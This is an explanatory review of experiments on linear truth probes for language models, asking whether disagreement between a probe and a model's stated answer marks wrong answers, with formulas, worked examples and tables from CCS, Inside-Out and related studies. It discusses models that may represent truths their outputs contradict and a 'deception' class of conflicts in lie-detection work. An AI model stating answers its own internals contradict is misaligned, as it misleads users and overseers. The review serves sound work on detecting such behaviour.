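# Does disagreement among language-model truth probes mark wrong answers? The experimental evidence

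## Reading a truth judgement from a language model, and what a disagreement can show

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a claim is true. Researchers build these probes because language models often give false answers, and because a probe has often been slightly more accurate than the answers of the model it was built on. The probe and the model each give a verdict on every claim, and sometimes the two conflict. A conflict could be used to flag the model's answer as wrong. How well this works depends on how often the verdicts conflict, which one is right when they do, and what kinds of claims they conflict on.

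Probes need access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many are small by 2026 standards.

### Activations

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models the claim "The city of Chicago is in Canada". A language model splits such text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) probed in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Only the last layer's numbers for the last token feed directly into the choice of the next word. The rest are intermediate results that users don't see.

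Reading a truth judgement from a language model requires choosing which activations to probe. To make that choice, Marks and Tegmark tested which activations affect the model's answer. They took a prompt containing a false claim about Chicago, replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto" to make the claim true, and saved the model's activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt, swapped in one saved activation at one token and one layer, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the sentence including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. They placed their probes at the full stop, which comes after the whole claim but before the answer. Most other researchers probe the last token of the prompt.

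### Output readings

The easiest way to read a truth judgement is to ask "Is the city of Chicago in Canada?" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to Yes and No as the next word. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the logit margin is the score for Yes minus the score for No. A margin of −2 means No, with Yes getting about 12% of the two words' combined probability. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as $m = u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation vector and $u$ is a fixed direction that comes with the model. If the model has to pick one of the two words, the sign of $m$ determines its answer. The output reading is therefore already a linear readout of activations, and a probe differs from it by using another direction, its own threshold and usually another layer.

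A researcher can also prompt the model to write down its confidence, such as "80% sure", or to judge an answer it has already given. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced a widely used version of this self-judgement, in which the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is true. Written confidence can differ from token probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and downstream programs get only the written text, so they rely on the written confidence.

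The confidence read from a model's output depends on the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time when the answers followed a bare question, and 76% of the time when they followed the prompts that had originally produced them. The models' written confidence in the same answers did so 70% of the time, which was better than token probability after a bare question but worse than token probability after the original prompt. The number of disagreements between outputs and probes could therefore also change with the prompt.

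### Supervised probes

A supervised probe learns from claims that somebody has already marked true or false. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies the activation vector $a$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the true examples score high and the false ones low. A mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Its direction is the average activation of the true examples minus the average of the false ones, $\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$. The Chicago claim scores low if its activation lies towards the false average.

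Marks and Tegmark proposed the mass-mean probe because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. If the model represents another property along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the overlap, because the tilt separates the training examples more cleanly. A tilted boundary is useful for new claims of the same kind as the training set, so for those they multiply the mass-mean direction $\theta$ by the inverse covariance matrix of the data to get one. Two probes can be equally accurate and still point in quite different directions. On the larger models the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate, but their directions had different effects when Marks and Tegmark pushed the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along each one to make the model treat false claims as true. On a scale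 from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success), a logistic direction trained on city claims scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction scored 0.77.

A supervised probe's accuracy does not by itself show what the probe has learned. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and on the two larger LLaMA-2 models these probes classified more than 95% of claims about Spanish vocabulary correctly. This is decent evidence that the probes learned something more general than arithmetic, but what they learned may still not be truth. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial claims, and they acknowledge that such claims cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

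### Unsupervised probes

Labels are a problem for questions that people cannot mark reliably. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them, using the fact that a yes–no question cannot have both answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs: "Is the city of Chicago in Canada? Yes" and the same text ending in "No". The largest difference between the two activations is simply the last word, so they subtract the average Yes activation from every Yes version and the average No activation from every No version. A linear probe then turns each half into a probability of being true, $p^{+}$ for the Yes version and $p^{-}$ for the No version, and training minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

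$$L = \left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Giving 0.5 to every statement would also make it zero, so the second term, for confidence, penalises a pair in which neither probability is close to zero. For the Chicago pair, the loss is 0 + 0.01 if the probe gives 0.1 and 0.9, 0 + 0.25 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 + 0 if it gives 0 and 0. The verdict is the average $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^{+} + 1 - p^{-}\right)$, which for 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.1, meaning No.

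Swapping the numbers, so that the false Yes version gets 0.9 and the No version 0.1, leaves the loss unchanged. CCS therefore finds a direction but does not determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both orientations against the test labels and kept the better one, although they also sketch a way to choose without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps whichever orientation ranks the items better. So the "unsupervised" probes in these experiments did receive a small amount of supervision.

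A simpler method subtracts the No activation from the Yes activation in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. It assumes that truth is the largest remaining difference once the effect of the last word is removed. In the 2022 experiments, averaged over five models, the principal component was 70.1% accurate and CCS 71.2%. The models' own outputs reached 67.2% after a threshold correction, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Neither method specifies that the direction must represent truth, so either can find another salient feature instead, such as political leaning.

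| Reading | Truth labels needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, self-judgement in words | None | Generated text |
| Yes/No probability, logit margin | None, or a few to correct the threshold | Token scores |
| Supervised probe | A training set of labelled claims | Activations |
| Unsupervised probe | None to fit, some to choose the orientation | Activations for contrast pairs |

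### Scores, thresholds and verdicts

All of these readings except a bare Yes or No start as scores, which researchers evaluate by AUROC and calibration, two measures that are easy to confuse. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item (such as a true claim or a right answer) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. Calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

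Two readings can be checked for disagreement only after a threshold has turned each score into a verdict, and a badly placed threshold can make many verdicts wrong. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered Yes to every one, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its logit margin nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.887, since valid conclusions mostly got larger margins than invalid ones. All the margins were on the Yes side of zero, on average 4.6 standard deviations above it. Fitting the threshold alone raised accuracy to 81%. Two readings can therefore order claims in nearly the same way and still conflict on half of them if their thresholds differ.

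### What a disagreement can show

Suppose each claim is either true or false, and each reading returns one of those two verdicts. Whenever the readings disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Call the output's error rate $p$, the probe's error rate $q$, and the share of items on which both are wrong $j$, the joint error rate. The output alone is wrong on $p - j$ of the items and the probe alone on $q - j$, so they disagree on $p + q - 2j$. This is the case of a single pair in a general result about binary classifiers that Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, prove. They also note a practical advantage: the disagreement rate needs no truth labels, because it only compares one verdict with the other. The share of disagreements in which the output is the wrong one is

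$$\frac{p - j}{p + q - 2j}$$

Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, a model's output is wrong on 200, a probe is wrong on 150, and both are wrong on 80. Then only the output is wrong on 120 items, only the probe is wrong on 70, and both are right on 730. They disagree on 190 items, or 19%. The output is wrong on 120 of those (63%), and on 80 of the 810 where they agree (about 10%). Coverage, the share of the output's errors that disagreement exposes, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. Disagreement is useful here because a person who checks all 190 disputed items finds 120 errors, while checking 190 items at random would find about 38.

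If a coin flip replaces the probe, it is wrong on half of all items and on half of the output's errors, so $q = 0.5$ and $j = 0.1$. The readings then disagree on 50% of items, and the output is wrong on 20% of those. This is its ordinary error rate, so disagreement carries no information about whether the output is wrong. Coverage is still 50%, because the coin disagrees with the output on half of all items, whether or not the output is wrong. A coverage figure therefore means little without the share of items on which the readings disagree.

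The joint error rate does a lot of the work. Holding the two error rates at 20% and 15% and varying only $j$ gives:

| Joint error rate | Items in disagreement | Output wrong when they disagree | Output wrong when they agree | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| 3% (independent errors) | 29% | 59% | 4% | 85% |
| 8% | 19% | 63% | 10% | 60% |
| 15% (every probe error shared) | 5% | 100% | 16% | 25% |

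The alarm in the bottom row flags only wrong answers, which makes it look the most impressive, but it misses three quarters of the errors.

Whatever the joint error rate, $p - j$ is larger than $q - j$ exactly when $p$ is larger than $q$. The less accurate reading is therefore always wrong in most of the disagreements, and the overlap between the errors affects only the size of that majority. If a probe trained on thousands of labelled claims is more accurate overall than an untrained Yes or No, there must be more cases where the probe is right and the answer is wrong than the reverse. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives a striking example, in which a model's output identifies the singer Sting as a police officer and a probe gets it right. Such an example proves little by itself, because even the coin flip would produce 100 of them in every 1,000 items.

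The Qwen3-0.6B case shows that a high share of disagreements in which the output is wrong can mean little. A linear probe on that model was 89.8% accurate on the same conclusions. Given the probe's 10.2% error rate and the output's 50%, the formula implies that the output must be wrong in 83% to 100% of the disagreements, however much their errors overlap. Most of that high share comes from one badly placed threshold.

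Small samples also make it hard to tell a real effect from chance. With only 19 disagreements, the worked example would give a split of about 12 to 7 against the output, and 19 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

With two possible verdicts, a rule that keeps the model's answer unless the probe disagrees, and then takes the probe's verdict, returns the probe's verdict on every item. Its error rate is therefore $q$, whatever the model answers. Using disagreement can improve on following the probe alone only if it triggers a further step, such as a human check, or if the rule also uses the confidence of each reading.

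Errors that the readings share never raise the alarm at all. In the worked example these are the 80 items on which both are wrong, and they look just like the 730 on which both are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this quantity into a part that independent errors would produce anyway and a part due to correlation:

$$j = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

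Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two readings' errors, which is about 0.35 in the worked example. They measured it on false claims only, between probes on two different models, and found an average of 0.28 for mass-mean probes. Their version of coverage is the share of the more accurate reading's errors that the other reading exposes. It averaged 0.39 for logistic probes and 0.43 for mass-mean probes, so on average the other probe missed more than half of the better probe's errors. An output and a probe on the same model share all the computation up to the probe's layer, so their errors may well overlap more than those of probes on different models, but this would have to be measured.

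### Three explanations for the disputed items

Even a reliable finding that the output is wrong in most disagreements would not show what kinds of claims are disputed. They may be common misconceptions. Burns and colleagues note that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat popular errors. If its activations also carry the correct answer, a probe could recover it, and disagreements should be concentrated on popular falsehoods, with the probe correct. But if the training text mostly repeats the error, the activations may carry only the error. The probe and the output would then both be wrong, and no disagreement would flag the misconception. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that the false claims two readings both accept may be misconceptions of this sort, or may merely look familiar as text.

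The disputed items might instead be contested claims. The derivation assumes that one verdict is right, but a statement like "taxes on the rich are too low" may have no agreed answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed such political statements with solutions to maths problems, and treated an intermediate score as the desirable result for the political ones. When two readings both score a statement close to their thresholds, they will often give opposite verdicts without either being in error. If the dataset labels the statement true or false anyway, one of them is counted as wrong. On this account, disagreements should be most common where both scores are close to the threshold and people are also divided.

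Disagreement may instead come from noise in the probe. Logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B fits 4,096 weights, often from a couple of thousand examples, so a different sample would give somewhat different weights and flip some verdicts. If a probe copied the output and then reversed one verdict in ten at random, it would disagree on 10% of items, and the output would be wrong on 20% of those, the same as its overall error rate. Refitting the probe on fresh examples would test for noise, since disagreements caused by it should mostly move to other items.

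## Counting disagreements between outputs and supervised probes

Interest in these disagreements began when Burns and colleagues compared the accuracy of CCS with that of zero-shot answers, which a model gives to prompts without worked examples. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and yes–no questions. Many models favour one answer word over the other, so Burns and colleagues also scored the outputs with a corrected threshold that put half of the answers on each side, matching the balanced labels. The table leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

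| Model | Output | Output, threshold corrected | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat the raw output by 8.4 points on average, but correcting the threshold removed just over half of that lead. Most of the remaining 4 points come from T5. Without it, CCS beat the corrected output by only about 1.9 points on average, and on RoBERTa it did worse than the output. CCS was also weak on GPT-J, the only one of the five models built like today's chatbots, which generate text one token at a time. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky et al. (2023) studied why CCS does poorly on such models and improved it.

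Burns and colleagues also tried to make the outputs worse without affecting the probe. They put a list of absurd answers before each question, including a claim that telescopes work by eye beams. UnifiedQA's corrected accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answer internally when its output was wrong. A prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, however, so the drop may have come from the odd text rather than the falsehoods in it. The probe's accuracy also held up only for some activations. When CCS read them from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part of the model that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the output's.

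They described their work as a step towards finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say". Others soon described supervised probes in similar terms. Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden activations to predict whether a statement was true, including statements the model generated itself. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used a few hundred labelled examples to find directions in the activations associated with truthful answers. Pushing the activations of Alpaca, a small chat model, along these directions raised its truthfulness score on a benchmark of misleading questions from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper concluded that a model may represent how likely something is to be true even while it produces falsehoods.

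An accuracy gap is weak support for that idea. In a December 2023 talk, Stephen Casper, who worked with Liu and colleagues on the first detailed count of disagreements, illustrated the problem with a model that is 70% accurate and a probe that is 75% accurate. This gap could arise if, out of 1,000 items, the probe alone is right on 150 and the output alone on 100. That would look more like two imperfect classifiers making different mistakes than a model with hidden knowledge about 5% of the items.

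### Two models and three datasets

Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Both were already old in 2023, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. For each model, they compared a query, which uses the output probabilities of the answer words, with a supervised linear probe on the final layer. They used one prompt template per experiment.

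Probing the final layer is a strict test for hidden knowledge, because the model computes its output from the same activations. The probe can't find information that earlier layers carry but the final layer doesn't. If it is more accurate than the output, the information reached the final layer and the model's own readout failed to use it. *RepProbe* (2026) makes this argument about newer models that count repeated actions in videos. A final-layer linear probe was still more accurate than the model's own answers, so this kind of gap persists in some models newer than GPT-J.

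The three datasets differ a lot in what a disagreement can show. SciQ has 13,700 science exam questions and was built by Welbl, Liu and Gardner with the help of crowd workers (*Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, 2017). BoolQ consists of yes–no questions that people typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" CREAK consists of claims that crowd workers wrote about well-known people and things, such as the true claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick.

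GPT-J did well on SciQ and very badly on CREAK. The last two rows of the table below apply the formula for disagreements to the accuracies, with the overlap between the two readings' errors ranging from the largest possible to none.

| GPT-J | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|
| Query accuracy | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe accuracy | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Possible share of items in disagreement | 4.5–27.3% | 20.6–78.6% |
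| Output wrong when they disagree | 58–100% | 63–100% |

CREAK has the larger gap and looks like the better case for hidden knowledge, but GPT-J's answers there were no more accurate than giving the same answer to every claim. That would be 51.6% accurate on the test set, according to *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). If GPT-J's answers were unrelated to both the truth and the probe's verdicts, the output and the probe would disagree on half of all claims. The output would be wrong in about 71% of the disagreements, because the probe is right on about 71% of all claims, and in only about 29% of the agreements. A disagreement would therefore still help to find wrong answers. But coin flips in place of GPT-J's answers would give the same figures, so counting the disagreements would add nothing to what the probe's accuracy already shows.

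The probe's 71% should also be compared with the accuracy of classifiers trained only on the text of the claims. Onoe and colleagues trained one that uses only which words a claim contains, weighted by how distinctive they are, and it reached 60.3%. This works because crowd workers write true and false claims slightly differently, with "many" and "several" more common in true ones and "not" and "only" more common in false ones. Onoe and colleagues consider these cues too rare to matter much for the dataset. But when they deleted the names of the people and things from the claims and trained a stronger text classifier on the rest, it reached 67.3%. The probe on GPT2-XL reached 63.5% and the one on GPT-J 71.0%. The training sets may not be comparable, so small differences between these figures mean little, but much of what the probes picked up could be the style of the claims rather than facts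 about their subjects.

Testing GPT-J's probe on CREAK's 200 extra claims would be a fairly easy check. These claims come in true and false pairs that differ by only a word or so, which removes most of the cues from style. On them, the word-based classifier fell to 52.0%, and the same kind of text classifier trained on the full claims fell from 80.3% to 61.5%. If the probe stayed near 71%, that would be much better evidence that the final layer contains facts that the answer leaves out.

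Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, found that always answering yes is about 62% accurate on their dataset. In the 2023 experiments, both the query and the probe scored close to that, so disagreements on BoolQ are mostly between two readings that carry little information about the answer. Clark and colleagues also checked 110 of the labels and disagreed with 11, six because the question was ambiguous or debatable and five because the annotator had misread the passage. An error rate of one in ten matters more for disagreements than for overall accuracy, because every wrong label on a disputed item counts the wrong reading as correct.

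That leaves SciQ as the only one of the three datasets on which GPT-J's query was clearly informative.

### Sorting the disagreements by confidence

Besides measuring accuracy, Liu and colleagues plotted each item by the probability that the query gives to the right answer and the probability that the probe gives to it. Items on which the two agree lie along the diagonal, and the rest fall into three classes according to how confident the query and the probe each are.

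"Deception" is the class that the talk of hidden knowledge would predict: the probe is confidently right and the query confidently wrong. Confabulation is a confident wrong answer from one reading where the other is unsure, and either the model or the probe can be the one that confabulates. Heterogeneity means that the readings do well on different inputs, so that one may be confident and right where the other is unsure. Take the false CREAK claim that one can drive from La Jolla, in California, to New York City in less than two hours. These invented probabilities for the right answer, "false", would put it in each class:

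| Class | Query | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Confabulation by the model | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Confabulation by the probe | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The output and the probe give opposite verdicts in all four rows, so a simple count of disagreements would treat the rows alike, even though they are very different as evidence. In the second row, the probe's score is barely on the correct side of 0.5, and a slightly different training sample could have moved it to the other side. Only the first and last rows suggest that the activations clearly carry the right answer, but in the last row the model's answer was close to a toss-up.

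"Deception" is an unfortunate name, and Casper himself said in the talk that it perhaps belonged in quotation marks. The term refers to a combination of two scores, neither of which measures intention. A badly worded prompt could produce the same combination, as could an overconfident probe that happens to be right.

Items where the query is confidently right and the probe confidently wrong matter as much as the "deception" items, where the reverse is true. If confident conflicts came from knowledge that the model fails to express, there should be many "deception" items and few of the opposite kind. Liu and colleagues mostly did not find this pattern. The probe and the query rarely gave confident, opposite verdicts on BoolQ and SciQ. They did so more often on CREAK, but the probe also made more confident errors there. On BoolQ and SciQ, only the query was right nearly as often as only the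 probe was. In most disagreements, at least one of the two had low confidence.

How much this counts against hidden knowledge depends on the dataset. On BoolQ, both readings were weak, so their disagreements should split about evenly even if the model holds better information elsewhere. The even split is more informative on SciQ, where both readings were good, but it still applies only to one linear probe on one layer. A plot of the probe's confidence can't show whether low confidence arises because the model has no clear answer, because the probe had too few training examples, or because it was applied in the wrong place.

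### Combining the two readings

If the query and the probe fail on different items, combining them should be more accurate than using either alone. Liu and colleagues tested this with a weighted average of the two probabilities:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{query}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the probe counts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a true claim that gets 0.9 from the query and 0.4 from the probe ends up at 0.65, so the combined verdict follows the query, which is more confident. Using confidence this way can improve on the probe's answer, which the earlier result showed is impossible for a rule based on verdicts alone.

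The average beat both of its parts in four of the six model-dataset combinations. For GPT-J on SciQ, its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe. It got 19 more answers right per 1,000 items, which is about a sixth fewer errors than the probe made.

This gain also limits how often the output and the probe could have disagreed. If the output, the probe and their average all used 0.5 as the threshold, the average could be right only when the output or the probe was right. The output must therefore have been right on every item where the average was right and the probe wrong, and there were at least 19 such items per 1,000. Because the probe was more accurate than the output by 45 items per 1,000, it must have been right alone on at least 64. GPT-J's output and probe therefore disagreed on at least 8.3% of the SciQ items, and the output was wrong in between 58% and 77% of the disagreements,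 whereas the accuracies alone had allowed up to 100%.

The disagreements included at least 64 of the output's 159 errors per 1,000, so coverage must have been at least 40%. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that the output is wrong on this dataset, but it doesn't justify always trusting the probe, because in at least 23% of disagreements the model's answer was right and the probe's was wrong.

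The gains from averaging are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hidden-knowledge hypothesis, in which the probe reads what the model knows and the output is a distorted copy of it. If that were right, the output should add no information to the probe. Casper interpreted queries and probes as different ways of making predictions from the same model, and he recommended combining them in lie detectors. The two combinations of model and dataset without a gain are less informative, because averaging can fail to help either when one reading contains nothing new or when its confidence is a poor guide to when it should override the other.

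### Better calibration, or more training?

Liu and colleagues concluded that in many cases the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers rather than from a larger share of confident, correct answers. Liu's 2023 thesis, *Truthfulness in Large Language Models*, similarly reports that a probe on the last layer improved accuracy by reducing confidence in incorrect answers.

Better calibration raises accuracy only if some verdicts change. If every score moves closer to 0.5 without crossing it, calibration can improve a great deal while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the query gives its answers 90% confidence on 100 items but is right on only 45, while the probe gives its own answers 55% confidence on the same items and is right on 55. The probe gets ten more items right, and accuracy counts each of them fully even though the probe was only 55% confident. An accuracy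 gap built from items like these is real, but it doesn't show that the model firmly "knew" the right answers to the items the query got wrong.

A better threshold can change verdicts too, as Burns and colleagues' correction showed. GPT-J's query had an accuracy of 50.4% on CREAK, which is near chance. The query may have contained no information about whether the claims were true, or almost all of its scores may have fallen on one side of the threshold, as happened with Qwen3-0.6B. The first explanation would mean that only the probe captured this information. If the second is right, the query's scores may have ranked the claims quite well, and refitting the threshold would have removed much of the 20.6-point gap.

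Casper attributed the difference in calibration to training. The probe learns from many labelled examples of the dataset it is tested on, while the query uses none. The probe can therefore learn how often claims in that dataset are true and how its makers phrase them, as well as anything the model represents about truth. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL (continued its training) on true examples from the dataset. When they queried it again, the query beat the probe. Casper added that they had also tried a contrast-consistency objective like the one in CCS in place of the supervised one, in experiments that are not in the paper, and that the fine-tuned model still did better.

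The probe's advantage disappeared when both sides had labels, which is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to treat that advantage as hidden knowledge. But the comparison equalises little besides the data. Fine-tuning can adjust any of GPT2-XL's 1.5 billion parameters, while a linear probe on its final layer has about 1,600 weights. The fine-tuned model may have learned new things about the task, or it may have learned to express what its activations already contained. The second possibility is compatible with hidden knowledge in the original model. Someone who has the labels and wants accurate answers should probably fine-tune. But fine-tuning changes the model, so checking whether an existing model's answers can be trusted still requires a reading of that model.

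A closer match would leave the model's weights alone and give the query a small amount of help, such as a refitted threshold or a better prompt. Changing the prompt alone could shift accuracy by as much as the 4.5-point gap between GPT-J's query and its probe on SciQ. When Burns and colleagues tried about nine prompts per dataset, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy had an average standard deviation of 5.2 points across prompts. They used mostly different datasets, so the comparison is rough. But because each experiment used a single template, some of the disagreements counted between GPT-J and its probe may have been due to a poorly worded prompt.

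## Cases where the probe was right and the stated answer wrong

In the 2023 experiments, a model gave only one verdict per item, which an awkward prompt could distort. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested the outputs more fairly in *Inside-Out*. They asked each of three models about 1,700 open-ended questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and compared how well several scoring methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe did best on all three models, which is the strongest evidence so far that activations can carry answers that a model's outputs don't reveal.

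### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a score. For one question, let $A$ be the set of right answers, including different names for the same thing, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. What the model knows according to a score $S$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\,\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right]$$

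$K$ is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. If $K = 1$, every right answer outranks every wrong one, and the model counts as knowing the fact fully. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal activations has a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three of the many possible output scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for length, because the product for a longer answer includes more numbers below 1. The third is the model's own judgement of each candidate answer. The internal score came from a logistic probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

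The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer. Each had one right answer that was hard to guess. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B answered the questions, and Qwen2.5-14B graded their answers against a reference.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma's six candidate answers got these scores:

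| Candidate | Right? | Generation probability | Adjusted for length | Self-judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
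| $K$ | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By self-judgement, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as correct, while "Volvo" scores higher than two. Self-judgement therefore gets five of the eight pairs right, and the probe gets all eight.

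When the same scores are converted to verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, the probe rejects all six answers, including the two right ones. Self-judgement accepts both right answers, but also the wrong answers "BMW" and "BMW Group". Each method is right about four of the six answers. They disagree on the four that self-judgement accepts, and each is right about two of those. So the probe can rank the answers perfectly and still be right in only half of the disagreements.

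The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output score for every combination of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. (In the Volvo example, going from 5/8 to 8/8 is a relative gap of 60%.) Self-judgement was the best output score throughout, and on Llama it removed much of the gap between the other output scores and the probe. Asking a model a follow-up question can therefore reveal some of what seems hidden when it generates an answer.

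A misplaced threshold of the kind Villuri and colleagues found cannot explain this gap, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores within a question. Training is a more serious problem, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores used no labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts, so the probe could not memorise the answers, but it could still learn which activations go with a good answer to a question about record labels.

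For each question, the probe was trained on a right and a wrong answer from a model that normally got the question right. The usual alternative is to label whatever the model answers, but then most right answers come from questions that are easy for the model and most wrong ones from questions that are hard for it. A probe trained that way may learn to tell easy questions from hard ones. It would then give similar scores to all answers to the same question, and its $K$ would be poor.

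Gekhman and colleagues did not count how often self-judgement ranked the answers to a question better than the probe did. Any such questions would only have reduced the probe's average lead.

### True answers that the models never produced

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the true answer to the candidates. The probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sample was wrong. The 9% fell to 7.2% when they also required the true answer to have a generation probability below 1% and counted other names for it as right.

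This result is hard to attribute to a probe that merely copies how likely the model is to give each answer. The model is very unlikely to give an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, so such a probe would rank that answer at the bottom. The training data would, if anything, strengthen this tendency, because its right answers were the model's top choices and its wrong ones came from deliberately random sampling.

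The wording of the answers is a more plausible shortcut. The training set kept a right answer only if it matched the dataset's wording exactly, and the true answers that Gekhman and colleagues added used that wording too. A probe might therefore have learned to favour names in the dataset's standard form. An easy test would be to add an answer that is correct for a different question of the same type, such as another manufacturer. If the probe often ranked that answer first as well, the 9% would be much too high. Many of the models' wrong answers are also ordinary names in standard form, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

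Even if the 9% figure holds up fully, the probe can't correct any answers by itself, because someone has to supply the true answer before the probe can rank it first. Alone, the probe could give low scores to all the wrong answers the model produces, but a high rank for a true answer the model didn't produce doesn't guarantee that.

### Choosing among sampled answers

A more practical test uses the probe to choose among the answers the model produced. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly under several rules for choosing an answer. The ordinary answer is the one the model gives when it always takes the most probable next token.

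| Rule | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most frequent of 1,000 | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
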